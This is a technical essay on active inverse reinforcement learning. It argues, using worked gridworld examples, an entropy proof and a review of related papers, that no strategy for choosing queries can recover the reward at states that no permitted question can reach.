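# Can choosing which demonstrations to ask for overcome missing information in inverse reinforcement learning?

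## What inverse reinforcement learning infers and what an active learner may ask

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from the behaviour of an expert, who may be a person or a computer program. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The uses of inverse reinforcement learning include engineering tasks whose reward is too hard to write down by hand, and the study of animal behaviour (Skalse, 2025, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

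In most early methods, the learner passively took whatever demonstrations it was given. But an expert's time is scarce, and Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the risky situations in which a machine most needs to behave well may be rare in ordinary demonstrations. Active querying addresses these problems by letting the learner choose each question based on earlier answers. This clearly reduces the number of questions the expert must answer. To see whether it can also make up for situations in which the expert never answers, we first need to know what the learner is trying to infer.

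### The decision process and the expert

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, and dynamics P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward r(s, a) attaches to each action in each state. To keep long-run totals finite, the model either stops after a fixed number of steps, the horizon, or multiplies each later reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value from a state s is the total discounted reward that it collects on average:

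V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

Regret is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy in use, both under the true reward.

Suppose, for example, that a robot can step left or right in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Stepping into cell 1 gives a reward of 10, stepping into cell 5 gives 7, and either one ends the run. Every other step gives −1. With γ = 0.9, a robot in cell 3 that walks left collects −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and one that walks right collects −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3. The best policy goes left from cells 2 and 3 and right from cell 4. A policy that always goes right has a regret of 2.7 from cell 3.

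The extended example has a side room, cells 6, 7 and 8, with a solid wall between it and the corridor. A robot in the middle cell, 7, can step left for a reward u or right for a reward v, and either step ends the run. Every run starts in the corridor during training, but some start in cell 7 after deployment.

To get from actions back to rewards, the learner needs a model of how the expert's actions depend on the reward. The simplest one is the optimal expert, who always takes a best action. Real people slip, so many methods assume a Boltzmann-rational expert instead, who takes better actions more often. Write Q⋆(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The Boltzmann-rational expert then chooses a with probability

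π(a | s) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q⋆(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s. At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows the choices approach the optimal ones. In cell 3 the two actions have Q⋆ values of 8 and 5.3, so an expert with β = 1 goes left about 94% of the time, and an expert with β = 0.1 only about 57%. Other models exist (some authors assume only that the expert's regret stays below a known threshold), and the same behaviour leads to different inferred rewards under different models.

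### From behaviour back to reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and found the set problematically large. They called this degeneracy and proposed heuristics for selecting one reward from the set, preferring rewards under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin. Theorists have since tended to keep the whole set. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, describe this feasible reward set as all the objectives the expert may be optimising. Formally, it contains every reward function r under which the expert's policy achieves the highest value of any policy.

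In the corridor, suppose the learner knows every reward except y, the reward for reaching cell 5, and knows what an optimal expert does in cells 2, 3 and 4. Going left from cell 3 is optimal only if y is at most 10. Going right from cell 4 is optimal only if y is at least −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. Any y between 6.2 and 10 is feasible, and asking the same expert the same questions again would not narrow the range.

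The size of the set also depends on where the expert's policy has to be optimal. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) contrast an older definition, which requires optimality in every state, with a looser one, which requires only that the expert's policy earn the most reward from the usual starting states. Suppose every run starts in cell 3. The expert walks left and never enters cell 4, so the looser definition removes the lower limit on y. The upper limit stays, because the expert's choice to walk left shows that walking right would not earn more reward. Lazzati and colleagues observe that a policy starting from the same states as the expert never reaches the states on which the definitions disagree, so the difference is harmless for such a policy, but it matters when runs begin elsewhere.

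### What the learner may ask

In the basic form of active querying, the learner starts with a description of the environment, a prior belief about the reward, and an empty transcript, which will record the states it queries and the actions it receives. Round t then goes as follows.

1. The learner picks a state s_t by any rule it likes, using everything in the transcript so far.
2. The expert returns an action a_t, drawn from the expert's policy in s_t.
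3. The learner adds the pair (s_t, a_t) to the transcript and revises its belief about the reward.

When the budget of questions runs out, the learner outputs a reward function or a policy.

Learners commonly make this revision with Bayes' rule. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) showed how to combine prior knowledge with the expert's actions into a probability distribution over reward functions. Each candidate reward gains or loses weight depending on how likely the observed action would be if that reward were the true one. Suppose the learner thinks y is either 7 or 12, with even odds, and asks a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 for an action in cell 3. The expert goes left with probability 0.94 if y is 7 and 0.14 if y is 12. If the expert goes left, the learner's probability that y is 7 rises from 50% to about 87%.

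Bajgar and colleagues score each candidate question by its expected information gain, the average amount by which the answer would reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward. This differs from uncertainty about what the expert will do, as one of their experiments shows. The experiment used a six-by-six gridworld with mud, water and lava that carried unknown penalties, and a "jail" cell in one corner that no agent can leave. Every action in the jail is equally useless, so a Boltzmann-rational expert acts at random there. A rival method that sought out the least predictable actions made all its queries in the jail and learned nothing.

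A learner can aim to know the reward as precisely as possible, or only to produce a policy that does well under it. The second aim is easier because many uncertainties about the reward don't affect what the learner should do. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later paper by Bajgar and co-workers, presents a method for the second aim. The method chooses demonstrations to guarantee that, with high probability, the final policy is close to the best one.

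Everything so far has assumed that the learner may name any state it likes. Published protocols differ a good deal on this point.

- Any state. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace active learning in this field to a 2009 version of their own work, in which the learner asks for the correct action wherever it is least sure of it. Theorists call this kind of access a generative model: the learner names a state, whether or not anyone could get there, and receives an action.
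- A start state. The learner places the expert somewhere and watches what follows. Bajgar and colleagues argue that this suits tasks such as driving, where a person would rather drive for a while in a simulator than label a pile of unrelated snapshots. In gridworld tests, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) let the learner choose up to 30 start states and gave it five steps of expert behaviour from each.
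- Only states that the learner can reach. Here it has what Lazzati and colleagues call a forward model, which means that it must begin where the environment begins and get to a state by acting.
- The environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner rearrange the dynamics, for instance by building walls in a maze, and watch the same expert in each version. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have the learner pick from a fixed menu of dynamics. Their examples are a laboratory that changes the friction or mass of the objects a robot handles and a simulator that changes the state of the road.

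All four assume more access than a learner usually has in practice. Lazzati and colleagues say it is far from realistic to assume that a learner can query the expert wherever it wants, because in most applications the learner receives a fixed set of recordings.

### Why uncertainty about the reward remains

The most familiar reason for missing information is too few samples. A Boltzmann-rational expert in cell 3 sometimes goes right, and a learner that has seen three answers cannot tell a 94% preference from a 57% one. Asking more questions fixes this, and active querying was invented to fix it faster by choosing the questions well.

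A second source of uncertainty remains no matter how many answers the learner gets, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour in every state of the environment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, for example, does not change the optimal policy. A Boltzmann-rational expert's behaviour does depend on the scale of the rewards, but doubling them has the same effect as doubling β, so the learner can infer the scale only if it knows β. Theorists often remove the ambiguity by restricting which rewards they allow. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) admits only non-negative rewards that add up to one.

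Potential-based shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and add to the reward for each transition from s to s′ the term

F(s, a, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), because each step adds the discounted potential of the state it enters and the next step subtracts it. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, not on the agent's actions, provided that the potential is zero wherever a run ends. If cell 2 has a potential of 5 and every other cell has zero, stepping from cell 3 into cell 2 earns −1 + 4.5 = 3.5, and stepping on into cell 1 earns 10 − 5 = 5. The walk left from cell 3 is worth 3.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 8, the same as before, although the individual rewards are different. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that such terms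 never change the optimal policy, and that any other added term may change it unless one assumes more about the environment. Shaping doesn't change a Boltzmann-rational expert's behavior either, because it lowers Q⋆ by the same amount for every action in a state.

Even apart from rescaling and shaping, different reward functions can explain an agent's behavior equally well in a single environment. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Another square, y, may be worthless, or it may hold a smaller reward that the agent collects only when it lies on the way. Observing the agent in another maze can distinguish between these two explanations, so choosing the environment helps here.

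It often doesn't matter that so many rewards fit. Skalse points out that if all the remaining candidates lead to the same outcome in the intended use, nobody needs to tell them apart. For example, someone who wants a good policy for the corridor will get the same one from the original reward and the shaped one. However, his analysis takes the expert's whole policy as given and assumes that every state is reachable. He acknowledges that this is for mathematical convenience, but it removes the remaining cause of uncertainty.

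That cause is that the learner sees no expert action in some of the states that matter. In cell 7 the robot must choose between u and v, and answers from the corridor cannot help it choose, because the expert goes left from cell 3 with the same probability whatever u and v are. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner et al., 2022) shows that every feasible reward consists of a shaping term plus a penalty, of zero or more, on the actions the expert does not take. In cell 7 the learner does not know which action that is, so it does not know where the penalty goes. A wrong guess there loses the robot the whole difference between u and v, whereas an error about shaping loses it nothing in the corridor.

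Villin and colleagues find both lasting kinds of ignorance in their own setting. They show that, under given dynamics, no number of trajectories can reveal certain directions in which the reward might vary. These directions come from shaping and from changes to the reward at states that no policy reaches. *Data for IRL*, a forum post on learning human values, describes the same worry informally. It doubts that one could learn how people weigh safety and freedom during a pandemic by watching them discuss nuclear disarmament, where freedom hardly comes up. A commenter replied that dependence on context did not look like a crucial obstacle, and that people's poor planning and mistaken beliefs were more serious. That may be right about people, whose values in one setting are usually evidence of their values in another. In the gridworld, no such relation connects u and v to the corridor unless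 the learner assumes one.

Training states are the states at which the learner can obtain an expert action before deployment. Unseen states are those that can occur at deployment but at which the learner obtains no expert action in training. The information floor is the uncertainty about the reward at unseen states that would remain even if the learner knew the expert's policy exactly at every training state. It excludes uncertainty that further questions could reduce, and uncertainty about rewards in the corridor.

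### "Not yet visited" and "cannot be visited"

The claim that a learner cannot know the reward in a state "never visited in training" is ambiguous. The learner may simply not have asked about the state yet, or no permitted question may be able to reach it. Which of these is true of cell 7 depends on the rules. If the learner may name any state, it can ask about cell 7, and a single answer from an optimal expert tells it which way to step. If it chooses start states, it can learn what to do in cell 7 only if that cell is a permitted start. If it must walk to the states it asks about, the wall prevents it from ever reaching cell 7. If it may alter the environment, it can succeed provided that it is allowed to add a door and the expert then has some reason to go through it.

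If the rules let the learner ask about cell 7, then cell 7 is a training state it has neglected, and active querying solves the problem, because the learner can request a demonstration that a passive learner might never see. If the rules forbid the question, the argument goes, choosing other queries well cannot help. That claim needs a proof, because demonstrations can reveal something about cells the expert never enters. In the corridor, the expert never entered cell 4, but by staying away still revealed that the payment beyond it was no more than 10.

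## The argument that no order of questions settles the reward at unseen states

A learner can often get by with far fewer questions if it chooses each one in light of earlier answers. Suppose an expert walks left in the first part of a 1,000-cell track and right in the rest, and the learner wants to find the cell where the direction changes. Asking each time about the middle of the stretch still in doubt takes about 10 questions, while going cell by cell may take nearly 1,000. But a short argument from information theory shows that no way of choosing questions in the corridor can narrow down the reward at cell 7, in the side room.

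### The proof

The proof measures uncertainty in bits. A quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x) has entropy H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), so a fair coin flip has one bit of entropy and a quantity with four equally likely values has two. H(X | Y) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. The difference, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is the information that Y carries about X.

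Let R_unseen be the reward at the unseen states, π_train the expert's policy at the training states, and T the transcript. The learner's prior belief determines how R_unseen and π_train are related.

1. The learner picks each state s_t using only the transcript so far and, if it likes, some random numbers of its own that have nothing to do with the reward. Anyone who had the earlier transcript and the random numbers could work out s_t in advance, so the choice itself reveals nothing new about the reward.
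2. The expert answers with an action a_t drawn from π_train(· | s_t). For someone who already knows π_train, the reward at unseen states has no further influence on this answer.
3. Multiplying over all n rounds gives the probability of the whole transcript:

   P(T | reward) = Π q_t(s_t | earlier transcript) × π_train(a_t | s_t),

   where q_t is the learner's rule for choosing the question in round t. The reward enters this product only through π_train.
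4. The transcript is therefore a noisy copy of π_train, and a noisy copy cannot carry more information about a third quantity than the original does. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Here it gives I(R_unseen; T) ≤ I(R_unseen; π_train), and subtracting both sides from H(R_unseen) gives

   H(R_unseen | T) ≥ H(R_unseen | π_train).

The right-hand side is the information floor. The proof puts no restriction on the rules q_t and no limit on n, so the floor is the same for a learner that asks at random, one that maximises expected information gain, and one with an unlimited budget. Both entropies are averages over what the expert might do, so a particular transcript can leave less uncertainty than the floor. If the learner also acts in the environment and observes where its actions lead, the transcript gets longer, but the extra entries don't help as long as the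 dynamics are unrelated to the reward.

### The same argument with two rewards

The argument can also be made without the prior. If the expert follows the same policy at every training state under two reward functions, r and r′, then for any fixed way of choosing questions, every factor in the product above is the same under both. Each possible transcript therefore has the same probability under r as under r′, so no strategy for choosing questions can distinguish them.

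In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that if an object leaves the reward ambiguous, anything computed from it leaves the reward at least as ambiguous. This result also covers active querying, because once the learner's strategy is fixed, π_train alone determines the probability of every transcript.

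In the side room, suppose the true rewards are either u = 10 and v = 0, or u = 0 and v = 10. Whatever the learner asked in the corridor, its final policy steps left from cell 7 with the same average probability p in both cases. The expected regret there is 10(1 − p) in one case and 10p in the other. These add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more. No strategy can therefore guarantee an expected regret below 5, and a learner that asks nothing and tosses a coin gets exactly 5 in both cases.

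How many rewards fit the demonstrations depends on how much of the expert's policy the learner sees. Skalse proves that if the expert is Boltzmann-rational and its policy is known in every state, the rewards that fit differ only by potential-based shaping and by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. When rewards depend only on the state and the action, as in the corridor, only shaping remains. Skalse and colleagues also show that when the learner sees only an optimal expert's trajectories, the reward is nearly unconstrained even in states that the expert could reach but never visits.

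### Three conditions

The inequality can hold with a floor of zero, in which case it promises nothing. Three conditions decide how high the floor is.

- The access condition: no query ever returns an expert action at an unseen state. Without it, step 2 fails, because some answers would come from the expert's policy in cell 7 itself.
- The no-spillover condition: changing the reward at unseen states does not change what the expert does at training states. It holds for the side room, since the expert in the corridor can never get there.
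- The no-link condition: nothing known in advance ties the reward at unseen states to the reward at training states. It would fail if, for example, the learner knew that stepping left from cell 7 paid the same as reaching cell 1.

The inequality follows from the access condition alone. If the other two conditions also hold, π_train depends only on the rewards at training states, which carry no information about R_unseen. The lower bound then equals H(R_unseen), so the learner ends with as much uncertainty about the rewards at unseen states as it had at the start.

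The no-spillover condition can fail even when no door connects the corridor to the side room. An expert who wanted to help could agree on a code with the learner, such as walking right from cell 3 whenever v exceeds u. The expert's behaviour in the corridor would then depend on the side room. The proof therefore needs an expert who does the task without trying to teach.

The no-link condition can fail in a similarly indirect way. If engineers have closed off part of a building because it is dangerous, being barred from asking about that part is evidence that the reward there is low. But the learner has this evidence before its first question, so it belongs to the prior, and choosing different questions can't add to it.

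### When ignorance costs reward

Uncertainty about an unseen state, even if no choice of questions can remove it, leads to regret only if the remaining candidate rewards disagree about the best action and the deployed policy reaches a state where that action matters. Suppose v = 0 and u is either 3 or 30, with even odds. The learner lacks one bit, but stepping left is best either way, so the missing bit causes no regret. If u is instead either 3 or −3, the learner still lacks one bit, but now the best action depends on it. Someone who knew u would earn 1.5 on average, by stepping left for 3 half the time and right for 0 the other half. Someone who doesn't know u earns 0 on average whichever way they step. The expected regret is therefore 1.5 for each run that starts in cell 7, or 0.015 per run if only one run in a hundred starts there.

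Villin and colleagues prove a result with the same structure. Their learner chooses from a fixed menu of dynamics in n rounds and sees m expert trajectories in each, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. After an initial phase in which the learner tries every item on the menu in turn, they bound the regret under any dynamics P, on the menu or off it, by the sum of two terms:

regret under P ≤ Õ( d⋆ d_U / (n m) ) + O( g⊥(P) B² ).

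The Õ and O notations hide constant factors, and Õ also hides logarithms. In the left-hand term, d_U counts the independent directions in which the menu can reveal the reward, and d⋆ is a similar count adjusted for noise in the demonstrations. This term shrinks with more demonstrations, and choosing the dynamics well makes it shrink faster. The other term does not depend on n or m. In it, g⊥(P) measures how strongly the best behaviour under P depends on parts of the reward that nothing on the menu reveals, and B is an assumed limit on the size of the reward's weights. The term is zero if those parts don't affect behaviour under P.

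Villin and colleagues describe this second term as a bias that watching the expert on the menu cannot reduce. Their theorem is an upper bound, so it doesn't by itself prove that the bias is unavoidable. The two-reward argument supplies the missing proof, because if two rewards produce the same behaviour everywhere on the menu but call for different behaviour under P, every learner does badly on at least one of them.

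### Ten states, four of them barred

A small example shows what active querying can speed up and what it cannot change. There are ten unrelated states with two actions each. In each state, either action is equally likely to be the right one, and an optimal expert always takes the right one. The learner may ask about six of the states but not about the other four. After deployment it faces one of the ten states, each equally likely, and loses 1 if it picks the wrong action.

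The learner begins with ten bits of uncertainty. An active learner asks once in each open state and so learns those six bits in 6 questions. A learner that picks an open state at random each time often asks about states it already knows, so it needs 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) = 14.7 questions on average. Both are left with the same four bits missing. Each has a 4 in 10 chance of encountering a barred state and guesses wrong there half the time, so its expected loss stays at 0.2 no matter how many more questions it asks.

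If the learners can ask about all ten states but have only five questions each, the active learner leaves five states unknown, while the random one leaves 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, on average. Their expected losses are 0.25 and about 0.30. More questions do help in this case, and with ten the active learner has no loss.

| Questions asked | Four barred, active | Four barred, random | All open, active | All open, random |
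|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.06 |

For the first six questions, the active learner's expected loss is the same whether or not four states are off limits. An experiment that stopped after six questions would show active querying performing much better than random querying in both settings, but it would not show that the active learner's loss soon stops falling in one of them.

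### When the expert's route reveals something

The ten states are unrelated, so the expert's behaviour in one gives no information about another. In a connected environment, an expert's route often depends on the places it avoids. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and two routes lead to a goal. One takes 2 steps and passes through a muddy cell, where acting carries an extra penalty p. The other takes 4 steps and avoids the mud. The learner can ask the expert which route to take but can never get an answer about what to do in the muddy cell.

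The short route carries a total penalty of 2 + p and the detour a total penalty of 4, so an optimal expert who takes the detour reveals that p is at least 2. The no-spillover condition fails here, as it does for cell 4 in the corridor, but the learner gets no upper limit on p, because the expert would take the same detour if p were 3 or 300.

The floor is now lower but still above zero. Suppose the learner considers penalties of 1, 3, 10 and 300 equally likely, which is two bits of uncertainty. If the expert takes the short route, p must be 1. If the expert takes the detour, which has a probability of three in four, three candidates remain. On average, observing the expert's policy removes 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so the floor is the other 1.19. Skalse and colleagues find that, for optimal experts in general, the reward is effectively unconstrained outside the states the expert visits, except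 that the rewards for leaving the visited region may have to offset the rewards beyond it so that leaving does not become attractive.

The missing upper limit on p can matter. Suppose that after deployment the detour is blocked and the next way round takes 52 steps. If p is 10, the robot should cross the mud, for a total penalty of 12, and going round would lose 40. If p is 300, it should go round, and crossing would lose 250.

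Choosing which demonstrations to ask for helps here. If the learner can start the expert at places where the detour is 2, 8, 20 or 40 steps longer than the muddy route, each demonstration shows whether p is above or below that number of extra steps, and the learner can search by halving, as on the 1,000-cell track. But if the expert walks 40 extra steps to avoid the mud, the learner knows only that p is at least 40 and cannot distinguish 50 from 300 with any permitted question, because no available detour is longer.

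A Boltzmann-rational expert complicates the picture. If it chooses between the two routes with β = 1 (a temperature of 1), it takes the short one with probability

1 / (1 + exp(p − 2)).

Because the expert sometimes makes mistakes, every value of p gives a different probability of taking the short route. A learner that knew the expert's policy exactly could therefore work out p, so the floor is by definition zero. In practice the learner sees only the expert's choices, and a limit very like the floor remains. With p = 10 the expert takes the short route about once in 3,000 tries, and with p = 300 it practically never does. The two penalties look alike until a short-route choice turns up, and if p is 10 the learner needs about 8,900 questions for a 95% chance of seeing one. Each extra point of penalty multiplies that number by about 2.7, so for p = 20 it is close to 200 million.

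### Adaptive learners that cannot choose where to ask

Two recent papers on other learning problems prove limits for learners that adapt their questions. In both, the next situation comes up at random, and the learner chooses only what to ask about it. It is worth checking which parts of the results would still hold if the learner could also choose the situation.

*PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies a learner that has to classify instances that arrive at random. For each instance, the learner may ask one yes-or-no question about whether the correct label belongs to a particular set. In the paper's example, a doctor trying to identify the bacterium infecting a patient can try a drug that works against a known group of species, but learns only whether the drug worked.

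One lemma by Hutton and colleagues concerns a single instance x. It holds fixed the correct labels of all the other instances, the order in which instances arrive, and the learner's random choices. The learner's final prediction at x is then the output of a decision tree, a fixed scheme of questions in which each answer determines the next question, and the tree is no deeper than the number of times x came up. The learner may have used answers about other instances to decide what to ask about x, but with the other labels fixed, the answer to any such question is already determined. Hutton and colleagues conclude that adaptivity across instances is "immaterial" to their bound.

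If x never appears, the tree has no questions and the prediction is a fixed guess. If M labels for x remain equally likely given all the other labels, the guess is right with probability 1/M. This assumption is a form of the no-link condition, because if the other labels determined the label of x, M would be 1 and the guess would always be right.

The lemma's proof would still work if the learner picked the instances, because the tree would still branch only when the learner asked about x. The paper's main lower bound, however, depends on the learner not picking them. Under that bound, the learner needs a number of rounds at least proportional to D/ε, where ε is the target error rate and D measures how hard it is to tell labels apart using the permitted questions. To prove this, Hutton and colleagues build a case in which an uninformative instance comes up with probability 1 − 8ε and the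 informative ones share the rest, so the learner spends most of its time waiting for an informative one. If it could pick, it would go straight to the informative instances, and the factor 1/ε, which is 100 for a target error of 1%, would disappear.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, considers a learner that asks people which of two actions they prefer. Contexts arrive at random, and a fraction α of them are "hard". Two possible worlds have different rewards in the hard contexts and the same rewards everywhere else. In hard contexts people's answers lean one way or the other by an amount ε, and elsewhere they are coin tosses. Gaikwad proves that in at least one world the learner's expected regret after n queries is at least

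(γ/4) × exp(−n α κ), with κ = 4ε · artanh(2ε),

where γ is the loss from using the policy that is best in the wrong world.

The proof adapts the two-reward argument to worlds whose transcripts differ slightly. It measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the learner's observations in the two worlds. For an adaptive learner, the divergence between whole transcripts is the sum of the expected divergences of the individual answers. If the total is D, any method of guessing the world errs at least exp(−D)/4 of the time, on average over the two worlds. For the muddy cell, each question adds only about 0.0003 to D, so after 1,000 questions any method of telling a penalty of 10 from one of 300 errs at least about 18% of the time.

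The factor α appears in Gaikwad's bound because each context arrives independently of earlier events, and the learner decides only whether to ask about it. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the guaranteed loss is about 0.11γ. If the learner could choose the contexts, it could ask only about hard ones, so α would drop out and the bound would fall almost to zero. If the learner could not ask about hard contexts, the exponent would be zero and the loss would stay at γ/4 or more for any n. The true figure in that case is γ/2, because the two worlds would produce identical transcripts and the learner could only guess between them. The number n must count every context that arrives, not only those the learner asks about, because a learner that could recognise hard contexts could otherwise save its questions for them.

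In the setup as Gaikwad states it, the learner sees the same answers in both worlds. People choose the truly better action with probability 1/2 + ε in one world and 1/2 − ε in the other, but with two actions, the better action in one world is the worse one in the other. If action A is better in the first world, people there choose A with probability 1/2 + ε. In the second world they choose the better action, B, with probability 1/2 − ε, so they again choose A with probability 1/2 + ε. On this reading the lower bound is still true, but it is far too weak, since even unlimited questions about hard contexts would not help. Gaikwad's companion result, that a learner told which contexts are hard can find the right policy, would then be false. Both results make sense if people lean towards a fixed action, A in one world and B in the other.

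Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, let the learner choose the context as well as the two actions that people compare. To show the benefit, they construct a case with N contexts, one of which is unusual. In the ordinary contexts, the reward depends on a single unknown number, the same one in each. In the unusual context, it also depends on a second. A learner that draws T contexts at random, with T much smaller than N, probably never draws the unusual one, so it fits the simplest reward consistent with the answers and picks the wrong action in that context. They show that this happens with probability at least 1 − 2T/N, which is 98% for 100 questions and 10,000 contexts. Their own method asks where its uncertainty is greatest, and they prove that its worst loss in any context falls in proportion to 1/√T.

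Choosing helps here because the number of questions is limited, as it was in the ten-state example with five questions. With enough questions, the random learner would also come across the unusual context. If a rule barred that context, choosing would no longer help, because reversing the sign of the number that matters only there would change the best action there without changing any answer in the ordinary contexts. When a learner must walk to the places it asks about, the chance of reaching them plays the role of α. Lower bounds for imitation learning also rely on states the learner has not seen.

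### Is the argument a tautology?

One may object that this is true by definition. The learner finds out nothing about the unseen states if no question covers them, the expert's behaviour elsewhere doesn't depend on them, and nothing connects them to anything else.

A similar complaint in machine learning draws on the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that, averaged over all possible worlds, every learning algorithm does equally well on cases it has not seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal that differ in temperature, colour and smell, with two options for each, making eight kinds. Someone has tasted six kinds and wants to predict whether the other two are tasty. Those two could turn out in four ways. Any prediction is right about both bowls in one case, about just one bowl in two cases, and about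 neither in the remaining case, so its average error is one half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this average gives all four possibilities equal weight whatever the first six bowls were like, and that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

The criticism applies in full to the ten-state example. The rewards at the four barred states remain unknown because the example assumes that the ten bits are independent, and that assumption already implies that the other six states reveal nothing about these four.

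It does not apply to the inequality, which holds for any prior, including priors that make learning easy. Suppose the learner knows that each of the four barred states has a partner among the open states, and that the right action is the same in both 90% of the time. The no-link condition then fails, and about 1.9 bits are still missing after six questions, instead of 4. The expected loss drops from 0.2 to 0.04, and further questions cannot lower it. The order of questions also matters more than before. A learner that can ask only four questions should ask about the four partners, for an expected loss of 0.14. Asking about two partners and the two open states without partners gives a loss of 0.22.

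The two-reward version of the argument uses no prior, so its conclusion cannot depend on a pessimistic one. The argument is short, but people don't reliably foresee its conclusion, given how much adaptive questioning achieves on problems like the 1,000-cell track. It is harder to find out whether a given protocol meets the argument's conditions, because that depends on facts about the world that the proof cannot establish.

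Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude more modestly from the no-free-lunch theorems that a method that goes from data alone to conclusions must have some built-in bias. They recommend stating the bias openly, as a model that the user supplies along with the data, and judging the method by how well it does relative to that model. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning should be just as open about the no-link condition. Skalse and colleagues observe that when the reachable states in a learner's training environment differ greatly from those in the environment where it is used, the reward it learns will depend mostly on its algorithm's bias. Two learners with the same transcript but different built-in assumptions may therefore step in opposite directions from cell 7, and no further answer from the corridor can show which is right.

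## Asking for the expert's action at any state

If the learner can name any state and receive the expert's action there, the access condition fails and no state has to stay unseen. With an optimal expert, one answer per state is enough, so 36 questions give the learner a policy that is optimal from every cell of a 36-cell grid. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes more questions, especially where two actions are close in value, but the learner can still find an optimal policy without choosing its questions cleverly, as long as it asks about every state enough times. Experts will seldom answer that many questions, so since 2009 researchers have proposed rules for getting a good policy from fewer answers.

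The corridor shows how the rules differ. Suppose the learner knows everything except y, the reward for reaching cell 5, and believes that y is 7 with probability 0.9 and 12 with probability 0.1. The expert is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. For either value of y, the best action is left from cell 2 and right from cell 4. From cell 3, the best action is left if y is 7 but right if y is 12, when going right is worth 9.8 and going left is worth 8. A learner that wants a good policy should therefore ask for the expert's action in cell 3.

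### Where the expert's policy is most uncertain

Lopes, Melo and Montesano proposed the earliest rule in 2009. The learner samples reward functions from its current belief and calculates how often the expert would choose each action in each state under each reward function. If these probabilities vary a lot across the sample for a given state, the learner is unsure how the expert behaves in that state. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* writes this uncertainty for a state s as H(Π_s | D), the entropy of the expert's action probabilities Π_s given the demonstrations D so far. The learner asks for the expert's action in the state where this entropy is highest.

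In the corridor this score is 0.47 bits in all three cells, so the rule does not favor cell 3. The expert's behavior depends on y in every cell. In cell 4, for example, the expert goes right 69% of the time if y is 7 and 98% of the time if y is 12. Learning whether y is 7 or 12 would not change what the robot should do there.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning* gives a counterexample in which the rule picks the wrong state. In the first state, one action has a reward of 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the other has a reward of 1, so the learner already knows which is better. In the second state, each of the two actions independently has a reward of 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 otherwise, so the learner doesn't know which is better. With β = 2, the first state scores 1 bit and the second scores 0.86 bits, so the learner asks for the expert's action in the first state.

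The counterexample does not always hold for the version of the rule that Bajgar and his co-authors used in their experiments, which sorts each probability into one of ten bins, as the 2009 paper had proposed. In the state with the known best action, the expert picks that action with probability 0.9997 or 0.99999. If the bins are equally wide, both probabilities fall in the top bin, so that state's score drops to zero and the learner asks in the right state. With a noisier expert, the learner can still ask in the wrong state. At β = 0.5, the two probabilities are 0.88 and 0.95, which fall in different bins, so the scores are again 1 and 0.86.

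### Generalized binary search

*Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) treats the problem as a search through a finite list of candidate rewards. Each candidate prescribes an action in every state and has a weight, the learner's probability that it is the true reward. For each state, the learner adds up the weights of the candidates that prescribe each action. It then asks for the expert's action in the state where the leading action has the smallest total. If two neighbouring groups of states have different leading actions, both well supported, it asks in a state from one of those groups instead. After the answer, it raises the weights of the candidates that prescribed the observed action and lowers the others.

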